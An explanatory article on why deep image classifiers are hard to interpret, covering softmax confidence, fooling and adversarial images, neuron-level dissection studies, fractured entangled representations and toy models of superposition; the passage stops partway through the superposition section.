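# Why deep neural networks are hard to interpret, and what confidently misclassified images show about their learned features

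## How an image classifier works, and what its confidence and features are

A deep neural network is a program that computes its output through many successive layers of simple arithmetic, using numbers called weights. An image classifier is a deep neural network that takes a picture and assigns a probability to each label in a fixed list. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right label for most of the training pictures, so programmers don't write rules for what a dog or a school bus looks like. The trained network contains millions of weights, with no indication of what any of them is for. Interpretability researchers try to work out what such a network has learned to detect. Its mistakes are one source of clues, especially when it gives a wrong label a probability close to 100%.

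### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier receives a colour picture as an array with three axes: height, width and colour channel. In the common 8-bit format that Birchfield (2026) describes in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, each entry is a whole number from 0 to 255 for the amount of red, green or blue at one point. A picture 32 pixels on a side is therefore 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. These numbers are the classifier's only input, and they don't mark where the object ends and the background begins, or which pixels are more relevant than others.

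The basic unit of the network is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to produce its activation. The most common function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. For example, if a neuron using ReLU has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, inputs of 0.4 and 0.9 give 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.4, so the activation is 0.4. If the first input drops to 0.1, the sum is −0.2 and the activation is zero.

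A layer is a set of neurons that work on the same inputs, and its activations are the inputs of the next layer. In a convolutional network, the standard design for images through the 2010s, each neuron in the early layers takes input from only a small patch of the picture. The network uses the same weights at every position, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it occurs.

The nonlinear step is what makes deep networks powerful, and it also makes them hard to read. Without it, any stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum of the pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, begin their analysis with that easy case. If the score for class $c$ is

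$$S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c,$$

where $I$ is the image written out as one long list of pixel values, then the size of each weight in $w_c$ measures how much its pixel matters to the class. In a deep network no such list exists. The effect of one pixel depends on the values of the others, because those decide which neurons sit at zero. Simonyan and colleagues get around this by computing the linear formula that matches the network in the immediate neighbourhood of one image, which is legitimate and useful, but the next image needs a different formula.

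The last layer produces one number per label. These raw class scores are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative.

### From scores to confidence

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$, its probability is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Suppose a classifier has three labels, dog, wolf and sofa, and gives them logits of 5, 2 and 1 for a picture. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5. Dividing each by the total gives 0.94 for dog, 0.05 for wolf and 0.02 for sofa (these add to 1.01 because of rounding). The classifier's label is "dog" and its confidence is 0.94.

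Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from all three scores in the example makes every logit negative but leaves the probabilities unchanged. A confidence of 0.94 therefore doesn't show whether the score for "dog" was high by the standards of dog pictures, only that it was higher than the other scores by a certain margin. The ratio between two probabilities grows exponentially with the gap between their logits, so doubling the logits to 10, 4 and 2 raises the confidence to 0.997. Even with 1,000 classes, a logit about 16 above the other 999 is enough for 99.99% confidence if those 999 are equal.

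Dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one for every picture. If the three-label classifier is given a picture of a teapot or television static, it still splits the whole probability among dog, wolf and sofa. The most uncertain output it can give is one third for each label, but that requires equal logits, and nothing in the formula makes the logits equal for unfamiliar pictures. The classifier can answer "none of these" only if its designers add that as a class, with its own logit and training pictures.

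A classifier's confidence has the form of a probability, but it may not match how often the classifier is right. If the classifier is well calibrated, answers given with a confidence of 0.94 are right 94% of the time. The only way to check this is to count its right and wrong answers.

### Training, and the same gradient applied to the image

Training starts from random weights and a large set of labelled pictures. For each picture the training program computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. In the example above, the loss is about 0.07 if the picture really is a dog and about 3.1 if it is a wolf. The program then needs to find out which weights to change. Backpropagation, an application of the chain rule of calculus, works backwards from the loss and yields a derivative for every weight: how much the loss would rise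 if that weight rose slightly. The full set of derivatives is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and it repeats this over the training set many times.

The loss doesn't measure why the classifier got a label right. If a pixel pattern correlates with the label "dog" in the training images, weights that use the pattern to predict "dog" lower the loss, even if a person wouldn't consider it part of a dog. The loss also never reaches zero, because softmax gives a probability of exactly 1 only when the gap between logits is infinite. Further training on images the classifier already labels correctly therefore tends to widen the gaps and raise its confidence.

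Backpropagation need not stop at the weights. The chain rule extends down to the pixels, and there it gives the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel value. Simonyan and colleagues compare this directly with training: the weights now stay fixed and the image changes. Stepping along the gradient,

$$I \leftarrow I + \eta\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I},$$

raises the score of class $c$ a little each time. This is gradient ascent on the input. In their version the image starts blank, and the quantity to maximize is $S_c(I) - \lambda\|I\|_2^2$, where the second term is a penalty that holds down extreme pixel values. The procedure finds a local optimum, so the picture at the end is one of many that would score highly.

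The result depends on which quantity the procedure maximizes. Simonyan and colleagues maximized the logit because they wanted an image that concentrates on the class in question, and a class's softmax probability can also rise when the logits of other classes fall. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, maximized the softmax output itself because they wanted high confidence.

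Much of the work on confident errors relies on this gradient. Gradient ascent can start from a blank image or noise and build a picture that raises the score for a class or the activation of a single neuron inside the network. Researchers call the picture for a neuron a feature visualization. Gradient ascent can also start from a photograph and, with only tiny changes, alter the label while the photograph looks the same to a person. The gradient is useful even without ascent, because the pixels with the largest derivatives need the least change to move the score. A map of these pixels over the photograph is called a saliency map.

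### Discriminative and generative models

Nearly all image classifiers are discriminative models: they learn $p(y \mid X)$, the probability of a label $y$ given an image $X$. A generative model of the kind that Nguyen and colleagues contrast with them covers the joint probability

$$p(y, X) = p(y \mid X)\,p(X),$$

and so it also supplies $p(X)$, a measure of how likely such an image is to occur at all. With $p(X)$ to hand, one could discount a confident label on an image that resembles nothing in the training data. A standard classifier has no such quantity to consult. Its training only requires it to place boundaries between classes, and those boundaries divide up the entire space of possible inputs, including the parts where no photograph lies.

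Those parts are vast. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 entries with 256 possible values each, which makes $256^{3072}$ possible pictures, a number with about 7,400 digits. A training set might contain 50,000 of them. Almost all the others look like static to a person, but a discriminative classifier still gives every one a label and a confidence.

### Features and representations

Each layer between the pixels and the logits encodes the picture differently. A layer's activations form a vector, which is its representation of the picture. A layer of 4,096 neurons therefore represents every picture as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network has learned to detect, such as fur, a curve that opens to the left, or a statistical regularity that has no name.

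A network would be easiest for people to interpret if each neuron represented one concept. Someone could then label the neurons and see which concepts were active. In a distributed representation, each concept corresponds to a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. This gives the network far more capacity. Ten neurons that are either on or off can represent ten concepts at one neuron each, but they can form 1,024 different patterns.

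Researchers often model a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space. Suppose a toy layer has two neurons, with "fur" as the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "wheels" as the direction (0.8, −0.6). (ReLU is left out, so activations may be negative.) A picture with fur at strength 5 and no wheels produces the activations (3, 4), and a picture with wheels at strength 5 and no fur produces (4, −3). The first neuron responds to both pictures, so someone who looks only at that neuron may conclude that it has no sensible meaning. Multiplying each activation by the matching component of a feature's direction and adding the products gives that feature's strength. For the first picture, the result is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 for fur and 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0 for wheels, so the layer's activations distinguish the two features even though neither corresponds to a single neuron.

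The output layer already uses directions. It computes a class's logit by multiplying each of the last hidden layer's activations by a weight for that class, summing the results and adding a bias, so the class's weights form a direction. This makes it somewhat plausible that earlier layers also represent features as directions, but that remains a working assumption, and in a real network researchers have to discover the directions instead of choosing them. A real layer may also be harder to interpret than the toy layer, which holds two features at right angles in two dimensions. Under superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles.

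### The standard datasets and networks

Much of this research uses the same few datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training pictures of handwritten digits, in greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten mutually exclusive classes, such as frog, ship and truck, with 10,000 set aside for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet is far larger, with 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Papers that mention "ImageNet" usually mean the subset for the annual challenge, which has 1,000 classes and well over a million training pictures. Each picture in that subset has exactly one correct label, so if a photograph shows a dog on a sofa, only one of "dog" and "sofa" counts as correct.

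The networks differ mainly in how they pass information from layer to layer. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) introduced AlexNet, which has 60 million parameters (weights and biases), five convolutional layers and a final softmax over 1,000 classes. ResNet, from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), reaches 152 layers with the help of shortcuts that add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. The vision transformer, from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), cuts a picture into square patches and processes them as a language model processes words. It has far less built-in structure for images than a convolutional network. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, pairs an image network with a text network, both trained on captioned pictures. It can classify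 a picture by comparing the picture's representation with those of candidate labels written in words.

### Why confident errors are evidence about features

Correct answers reveal little about what a classifier has learned. Suppose that most photographs of huskies in a training set also contain snow. A network that detects the dog's face and a network that detects snow would then give nearly the same labels, so a high test score would not show which one had been trained. But if the network labels a photograph of a snowy bench "husky" with 0.99 confidence, it does not need a dog to produce that label and is probably responding to the snow.

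Confidently misclassified images separate cues in this way, and they come in three kinds. A fooling image is unrecognizable to people, so its pattern was enough to produce the label without the object. An adversarial example is a photograph with a slight alteration that people don't notice or don't care about, but that affected the label more than the visible object did. The third kind is an ordinary, unaltered photograph of a scene that contained the misleading cue.

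A confidently misclassified image is only indirect evidence of the features a network has learned. It shows that a particular input was enough to produce a particular output, but very different arrangements of weights and directions could link the two. If an optimization procedure generated the image, its starting point and penalties also affected which of the many sufficient patterns appeared. An ordinary photograph avoids this problem but contains many cues at once, which researchers have to remove or change one at a time to find out which of them produced the label.

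## What researchers see when they inspect weights and neurons directly

Reading a classifier's weights would be the most direct way to find out what it has learned, but large classifiers have too many to read one by one. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional classifier, has 197.8 million weights, which would take over six years to read at one per second without breaks. Even AlexNet, with 60 million parameters, would take almost two years.

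### Why size is the lesser problem

A single weight has no meaning by itself. It is a multiplier on the connection between two neurons. A weight of 0.37 has one effect if the neuron before it responds to fur and another if that neuron responds to sky, and what that neuron responds to depends on all the weights that lead up to it. This dependence is a bigger obstacle than the number of weights. If each weight had its own meaning, five thousand people could split ConvNeXt-L among them and finish in a day.

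The order of the neurons carries no information either. Suppose a hidden layer has two ReLU neurons. Neuron A has incoming weights 2 and −1 and an outgoing weight of 3, and neuron B has incoming weights 0.5 and 4 and an outgoing weight of −1. If someone swaps the two neurons along with their weights, the next layer adds the same two numbers in the opposite order, so the network computes the same function with a different list of weights. A layer of 256 neurons has 256! possible orderings, a number with 507 digits, and all of them give the same output for every picture.

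A large weight isn't necessarily an important one. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its activation ten times as large, but dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the change, so the rest of the network receives exactly what it received before.

For these reasons, researchers mostly look at activations. They run many pictures through the network, pick out those that most strongly activate a given neuron, and try to name what those pictures have in common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early success of this kind of inspection, which showed that AlexNet's early layers detected edges and its deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns.

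### Single neurons and random directions

Naming neurons one at a time presupposes that a single neuron is the right thing to name. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned this. The paper is better known for introducing adversarial examples, but its first finding concerns neurons. Let $\phi(x)$ be the vector of a layer's activations for picture $x$, and let $e_i$ be the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The pictures that activate neuron $i$ most are the ones with the largest value of

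$$\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle,$$

which is simply the $i$-th activation. Szegedy and colleagues replaced $e_i$ with a random vector $v$ and picked out the pictures with the largest $\langle \phi(x), v \rangle$. This is the score along an arbitrary direction that mixes all the neurons in the layer.

Szegedy and colleagues first compared single neurons with random directions using handwritten digits from MNIST. The pictures that most strongly activated one neuron were 0s, 5s and 6s, which share a round stroke at the bottom. For one random direction, the top pictures were nearly all 5s, and for another they were all 2s with a loop at the lower left. The same comparison on AlexNet, with ImageNet photographs, also produced groups of related pictures for both single neurons and random directions. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the activation space as a whole, and that individual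 neurons aren't a special way to divide it up.

The authors based this on rows of pictures that they judged by eye. They gave no score for how similar the pictures in each row were, so they could easily have missed a moderate advantage for single neurons.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the eye with a measurement. They assembled a dataset in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of a large set of concepts appears: objects, parts, materials, textures, colours and scenes. In a convolutional layer, researchers usually count the copies of a neuron at all positions as one neuron, or "unit". Each unit therefore produces a coarse map of where in the picture it is active. Bau and colleagues enlarged the map to the size of the picture and kept only the places where the activation was in the unit's top 0.5% over the whole dataset. They then compared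 this region, $M_k(x)$ for unit $k$, with the region $L_c(x)$ that people had labelled with concept $c$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

This ratio, intersection over union, is 1 if the two regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the ratio exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal area need to share only about 8% of that area to pass. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. They also asked people to check the labels. In an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first, counting only units that people could interpret at all.

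Bau and colleagues tested Szegedy and colleagues' claim on the 256 units of that last convolutional layer. They applied a random rotation $Q$ to the activations, so that each new "unit" was a random mixture of the old ones. A rotation loses no information. If $g$ is the rest of the network, then $g(Q^T r)$ undoes the rotation first and gives exactly the same answers from the rotated activations $r$. If random directions were as meaningful as neurons, the number of distinct concepts with a detector should have stayed about the same, but it fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. A longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also reports a significant drop for an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

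Both results can hold because the two methods test different properties of a direction. In the toy layer, where the "fur" and "wheels" directions are at right angles, a picture with fur at strength 5 and no wheels scores about 3.5 along the direction halfway between them, as does a picture with wheels at strength 5 and no fur. A picture with both scores about 7.1. The top pictures for this halfway direction might therefore all show dogs in carts, and a viewer would find them coherent. But the direction is a poor detector of fur, because over the whole dataset it responds just as much to wheels. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the top pictures, which can seem coherent even for a mixed direction. Bau and colleagues checked where the activation fell, over the whole dataset, against a fixed list of human concepts.

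One plausible reason for the neurons' advantage is that ReLU acts on each neuron separately. The network therefore treats the neuron axes differently from other directions, and training may align some features with them. The rotation experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation. But the rotation removed most of the match between neurons and human concepts without changing accuracy, so a classifier's test score doesn't show whether its neurons are readable.

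### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A unit can match more than one concept. When a unit passed the threshold for several, Bau and colleagues kept only the best match, so their count of detectors doesn't show how many units also matched an unrelated concept.

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several things with no obvious connection, are common. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports some early examples from the fully connected layers near the end of an image classifier. For one hidden neuron, its feature visualization method kept producing the same hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, wherever the optimization started. Other hidden neurons gave more uniform images, such as an arch or a quail-like bird. The neurons in the output layer were much easier to interpret, as one would expect, because training ties each of them to a single label such as "restaurant" or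 "ostrich" but doesn't tie hidden neurons to single concepts.

The dog-and-bathtub neuron shows why this could matter for confident errors. If it has a large positive weight to a dog class, a photograph of a bathtub will add to the logit for that class. Other neurons can also respond to the bathtub and offset that addition, so the error isn't inevitable, but a researcher can't tell whether they do by looking at this neuron alone.

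*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites polysemantic neurons as a main reason to prefer directions to neurons. These neurons may result from a distributed representation, in which researchers have often found directions that encode a single feature. They may also result from superposition, which is harder to undo.

Single neurons are still worth studying, even though some are polysemantic. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), which continued the dissection work, reports many interpretable units in the leading models of its time. In a scene classifier, these units helped to show which visual concepts the network relied on for each type of scene. But researchers can't assume that a neuron's most obvious meaning is its only one.

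### Larger vision models

Neurons could become less ambiguous as networks grow, because a larger layer has room to give more features a neuron of their own. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this with human participants in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They chose nine image networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet pictures and others on 400 million pictures from the web.

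Each trial concerned one randomly chosen unit. A participant saw nine pictures that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then judged which of two new photographs activated it more. The examples were photographs in some trials and feature visualizations in others. Guessing gives 50% correct, so people who do much better have understood something about what the unit responds to. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

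People shown photographs as examples were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. Neither a larger network nor a larger training set helped. People did slightly worse with ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, the newest designs in the comparison, than with GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, and the more accurate ones were no easier to understand. Feature visualizations were less helpful than photographs for every network for which they were available.

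The 80% is also a generous estimate, because the two photographs in the standard trial were among the most and least activating in the whole dataset, which made the choice as easy as possible. When Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme photographs, performance dropped sharply. The rows of pictures from Szegedy and colleagues have the same weakness, since a unit whose meaning looks clear at its highest activations can be ambiguous at all other levels.

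The experiment covers only single units, so it would miss any well-organized features that lie along combinations of neurons in a large network. But it is strong evidence that neurons don't automatically become readable as image classifiers get bigger and more accurate, at least up to 89 million parameters.

### Two networks that output the same skull

Nobody can check how a unit in a classifier responds to every possible picture. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, 2025) avoided this problem by studying networks with so few inputs that one image can show a neuron's response to all of them.

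A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) generates an image rather than classifying one. It takes a pixel's coordinates $x$ and $y$ and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it over every position produces one complete image, which shows everything the network can do. Plotting a hidden neuron's activation at every position likewise shows the neuron's entire behaviour, so researchers don't have to guess it from the few inputs that activate it most.

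The networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A user saw 15 images and chose the ones they found interesting, with no set target. An evolutionary algorithm then produced the next 15 by making random changes to the networks behind the chosen images, such as altering weights or adding neurons and connections. Other users could carry on from a published image. One line of descent produced an image of a skull.

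Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network to output the same skull. Gradient descent got stuck on the irregular Picbreeder network, so they first rewrote it as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the colour of every pixel. The resulting skull looks identical to the original. Since the two networks have the same layers, the Picbreeder weights were a possible solution, but gradient descent found a very different one.

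In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the gradient-trained network, the neurons' pictures are patchworks of fine, irregular patterns, and the two sides become symmetric only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call this second kind of structure a fractured entangled representation.

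"Fractured" means that the network handles one regularity with several disconnected pieces, where one piece would do. The function $|x|$ is a simple example, which Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use in a follow-up. A network can compute it exactly as

$$|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x),$$

and a single later weight can then set the slope on both sides at once. A fractured network would fit the left and right sides with unrelated groups of neurons. It could match $|x|$ closely on the training points, but changing one weight would bend one side and leave the other where it was.

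"Entangled" means that things that should vary independently change together. In an image generator, for instance, the neurons that set a person's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background. Entanglement shows up when someone changes the network and checks what else changes, so it differs from polysemanticity, which concerns what one neuron responds to. Kumar and colleagues suspect that fracture and entanglement make neurons polysemantic, but they don't demonstrate it.

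In their main test, a weight sweep, Kumar and colleagues gradually raised and lowered one weight while holding the others fixed, and redrew the image at each step. In the Picbreeder skull, one weight opens and closes the mouth, and another makes an eye wink. In a Picbreeder apple, one weight swings the stem around the top of the fruit. Sweeps in the gradient-trained skull smear and distort the image and nearly always break its symmetry. In the gradient-trained apple, a weight that changes the size of the fruit also changes the stem.

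The authors chose which sweeps to print. They say they tried to show both networks in their best light while keeping to typical cases, and they released the full set so that others can check. The rotation experiment raises the objection that the gradient-trained network may be orderly along directions that don't line up with its neurons. To test this, the authors re-expressed each layer along its directions of greatest variation, which made the pictures only slightly more orderly. They also swept groups of weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes, and the difference between the networks remained. Networks trained with only ReLU were similarly disordered. For these images, the disorder isn't just an effect of the choice of axes.

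### From one-image networks to large models

Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large models may have the same flaw. This is a big extrapolation from three small images (they also studied a butterfly).

The skull network's task is much easier than a classifier's, because its training data includes all 65,536 positions in a 256 by 256 image. It never receives a new input, so nothing penalizes it for memorizing the left and right halves separately. A classifier has to label photographs that weren't in its training data, so sharing one cat detector across many photographs is an advantage. Convolutional networks also have some sharing built in, since they reuse their weights across the picture. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation of symmetry. It might also produce more fragments with a lower loss, and they didn't run the experiment.

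The choice of images also favours Picbreeder. A Picbreeder network had already produced each target image, so a neat solution was guaranteed to exist, and people had selected the images over many generations. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) calls the earlier evidence limited for this reason.

For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on behaviour. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong all three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as a sign that the model had separate procedures for the same arithmetic. GPT-4 didn't make the mistake. They respond that a model can behave perfectly and still be fractured inside, as the skull shows. That's true, but it makes behaviour a weak test of the hypothesis,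 because inconsistent answers count in its favour while consistent answers don't count against it. Three trials per question is also very few.

*Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) provides better evidence of fracture in language models. It studied models trained on data that presents the same concept in different forms, such as one fact in two languages. In the worst case, the models learned a parallel internal representation for each form and shared nothing between them. In small models, early multilingual learning was almost entirely separate in this way. The paper isn't a reply to Kumar and colleagues, and because it concerns duplication, it supports the claim that representations are "fractured" more than the claim that they are "entangled".

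Follow-up work on the small networks has made gradient descent look less guilty. Do and colleagues, who are a separate group, trained dense networks on the Picbreeder images and then looked within each layer for neurons with nearly identical pictures. They removed one of each pair, retrained the network and repeated the process. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and the surviving neurons showed clearer shapes and consistent left-right symmetry. Standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights didn't have this effect. Depth mattered too, with a best number of layers for each image and worse results on either side of it. So at least part of the disorder was redundancy that could come out afterwards. (A person could read 5,477 weights in an hour and a half, which says something about how little of the difficulty is due to size.)

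They nudged each weight and asked a vision-language model whether the image still showed a skull. The score is the share of weights that got a yes. It needs some caution, because a weight that barely changes the image passes as easily as one that cleanly opens the mouth.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training instead. They added a second network to compress the first network's activations, and rewarded the first network when its activations were easier to compress. On the butterfly image, this produced visibly more regular neurons with nearly the same output. On a small arithmetic task, a network generalized to unseen problems in about one-twelfth as many steps. Lehman and Stanley, who worked on the original paper, are also coauthors of this one. If the result holds up, people don't need to breed networks by hand to get neat representations.

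To test whether these internal differences affect what a network does, Lehman and Stanley trained the skull networks to open and close the mouth over 30 cycles, using only the pixels in one region, and measured the damage to the rest of the face. The Picbreeder network kept the rest of the face intact, while the gradient-trained network gradually distorted it. The advantage disappeared when the new target was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull. Adding spare neurons to the Picbreeder networks made them forget more. In these toy cases, a tidy representation therefore helps only with changes that fit the way the network has divided up the image.

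None of these experiments involved an image classifier making a confident mistake. Sheppard and colleagues say that Kumar and colleagues trace confidently wrong outputs, among other defects, to fractured entangled representations. Kumar and colleagues were more cautious and left open how far such representations cause the known failures of large models.

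## Theory: how a layer stores more features than it has neurons

Kumar and colleagues suspect that disordered representations make neurons polysemantic. The superposition hypothesis explains such neurons without disorder. If a layer stores more useful features than it has neurons, some neurons must help represent several features. Training may favour this because it lowers the loss. Whether the stored features remain readable depends on the angles between their directions and on how often they occur together.

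### Activations as sums of features

The superposition hypothesis rests on a simpler one. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a layer's activations are approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, state it essentially as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i,$$

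where $h(x)$ is the vector of activations for picture $x$, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ in that picture, and $w_i$ is the feature's direction. The strength of "fur" can depend on the pixels in a very complicated way. Only the last step, from strengths to activations, has to be linear.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that representing features as directions suits neural networks because every neuron starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs. If a feature lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can detect it in one step by using that direction as its weights.

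The readout of feature $j$ is the sum of products $w_j \cdot h$, as in the toy layer with fur and wheels. If every direction has length 1, substituting the sum above for $h$ gives

$$w_j \cdot h = f_j + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i\,(w_i \cdot w_j).$$

The readout is the true strength $f_j$ plus interference, which is the sum of the contributions from every other active feature. The overlap $w_i \cdot w_j$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so perpendicular features don't interfere. In the toy layer the overlap was 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so both readouts were exact. But a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third feature would have to overlap with at least one of them.

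### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer with two neurons stores fur, wheels and feathers along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. Each pair has an overlap of −1/2. If only fur is present, at strength 1, the readouts are 1 for fur and −1/2 for each of the others. A ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, which leaves the correct values of 1 for fur and 0 for the others. This works at any strength, so two neurons can store three features without error as long as only one is active at a time.

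The trouble starts when features are active together:

| Strengths of fur, wheels, feathers | Activations | Readouts | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two equally strong features are present, each comes out at half its strength. If one is less than half as strong as the other, the weaker one disappears. When all three are equally strong, their directions cancel, and the layer outputs the same activations as for a picture with none of them. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder could tell those two cases apart.

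This arrangement can cause a feature to be missed but not falsely detected, because every overlap is negative. A false detection requires a positive overlap, which means two directions less than 90 degrees apart. A plane can hold at most four directions without any positive overlap, arranged as two pairs of opposites at right angles to each other.

### Why rare features can share

An even smaller example shows why this can be worthwhile. Let a single number store two features as $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), independently and with probability $p$ of being present. The readouts are $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ for $f_1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ for $f_2$. They are correct unless both features are present, in which case $h = 0$ and both readouts are 0. That happens with probability $p^2$, so the expected squared error, summed over the two features, is $2p^2$.

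The alternative is to store only the first feature and always report the second as absent, which has an expected error of $p$. Sharing is better when $2p^2 < p$, or $p < 1/2$, and its relative advantage grows as features get rarer because its error shrinks with $p^2$ rather than $p$. For features present in one picture out of ten, the expected error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without. For features present in one out of a hundred, it is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without.

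Many visual features are plausibly sparse, meaning that they are usually absent. Elhage and colleagues note that most positions in an image don't contain a horizontal edge, a curve or a dog's head.

The ReLU is essential here. Shi and colleagues calculate that without it, even the best linear readout of $h$ explains only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are.

### Small networks that learn to share

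These examples show that sharing can work, but not that training would find it. Elhage and colleagues tested this with networks so small that every direction is visible. Their inputs were synthetic lists of $n$ feature strengths. Each strength was zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list into $m < n$ numbers and then reconstruct it:

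$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b).$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, which the network uses both to write features and to read them. Training minimized the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by its importance $I_i$. The data contained no pictures or labels, so the researchers knew exactly what the features were.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on their sparsity. When the features were always active, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important ones and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions and dropped the fifth. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. A version without the final ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

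The loss explains this pattern. For inputs with a single feature at strength 1, it is

$$\sum_i I_i\bigl(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\|w_i\|^2+b_i)\bigr)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot w_j+b_j)^2 .$$

The left-hand sum falls when the network gives a feature a direction, and the right-hand sum is the loss from interference. When the bias is zero, negative overlaps add nothing to the loss, which is why opposite pairs appear before the pentagon.

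In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, so a ReLU alone would let false signals through. The trained networks suppressed these signals with a negative bias and lengthened the directions to compensate. For example, with a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, a feature at strength 1 produces an output of 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and its neighbours' outputs are 0.45 − 0.45 = 0. Weak signals shrink, however, so the same feature at strength 0.5 produces an output of only about 0.28.

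Larger versions behaved similarly. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself. For directions of length 1, their measure comes to

$$D_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}.$$

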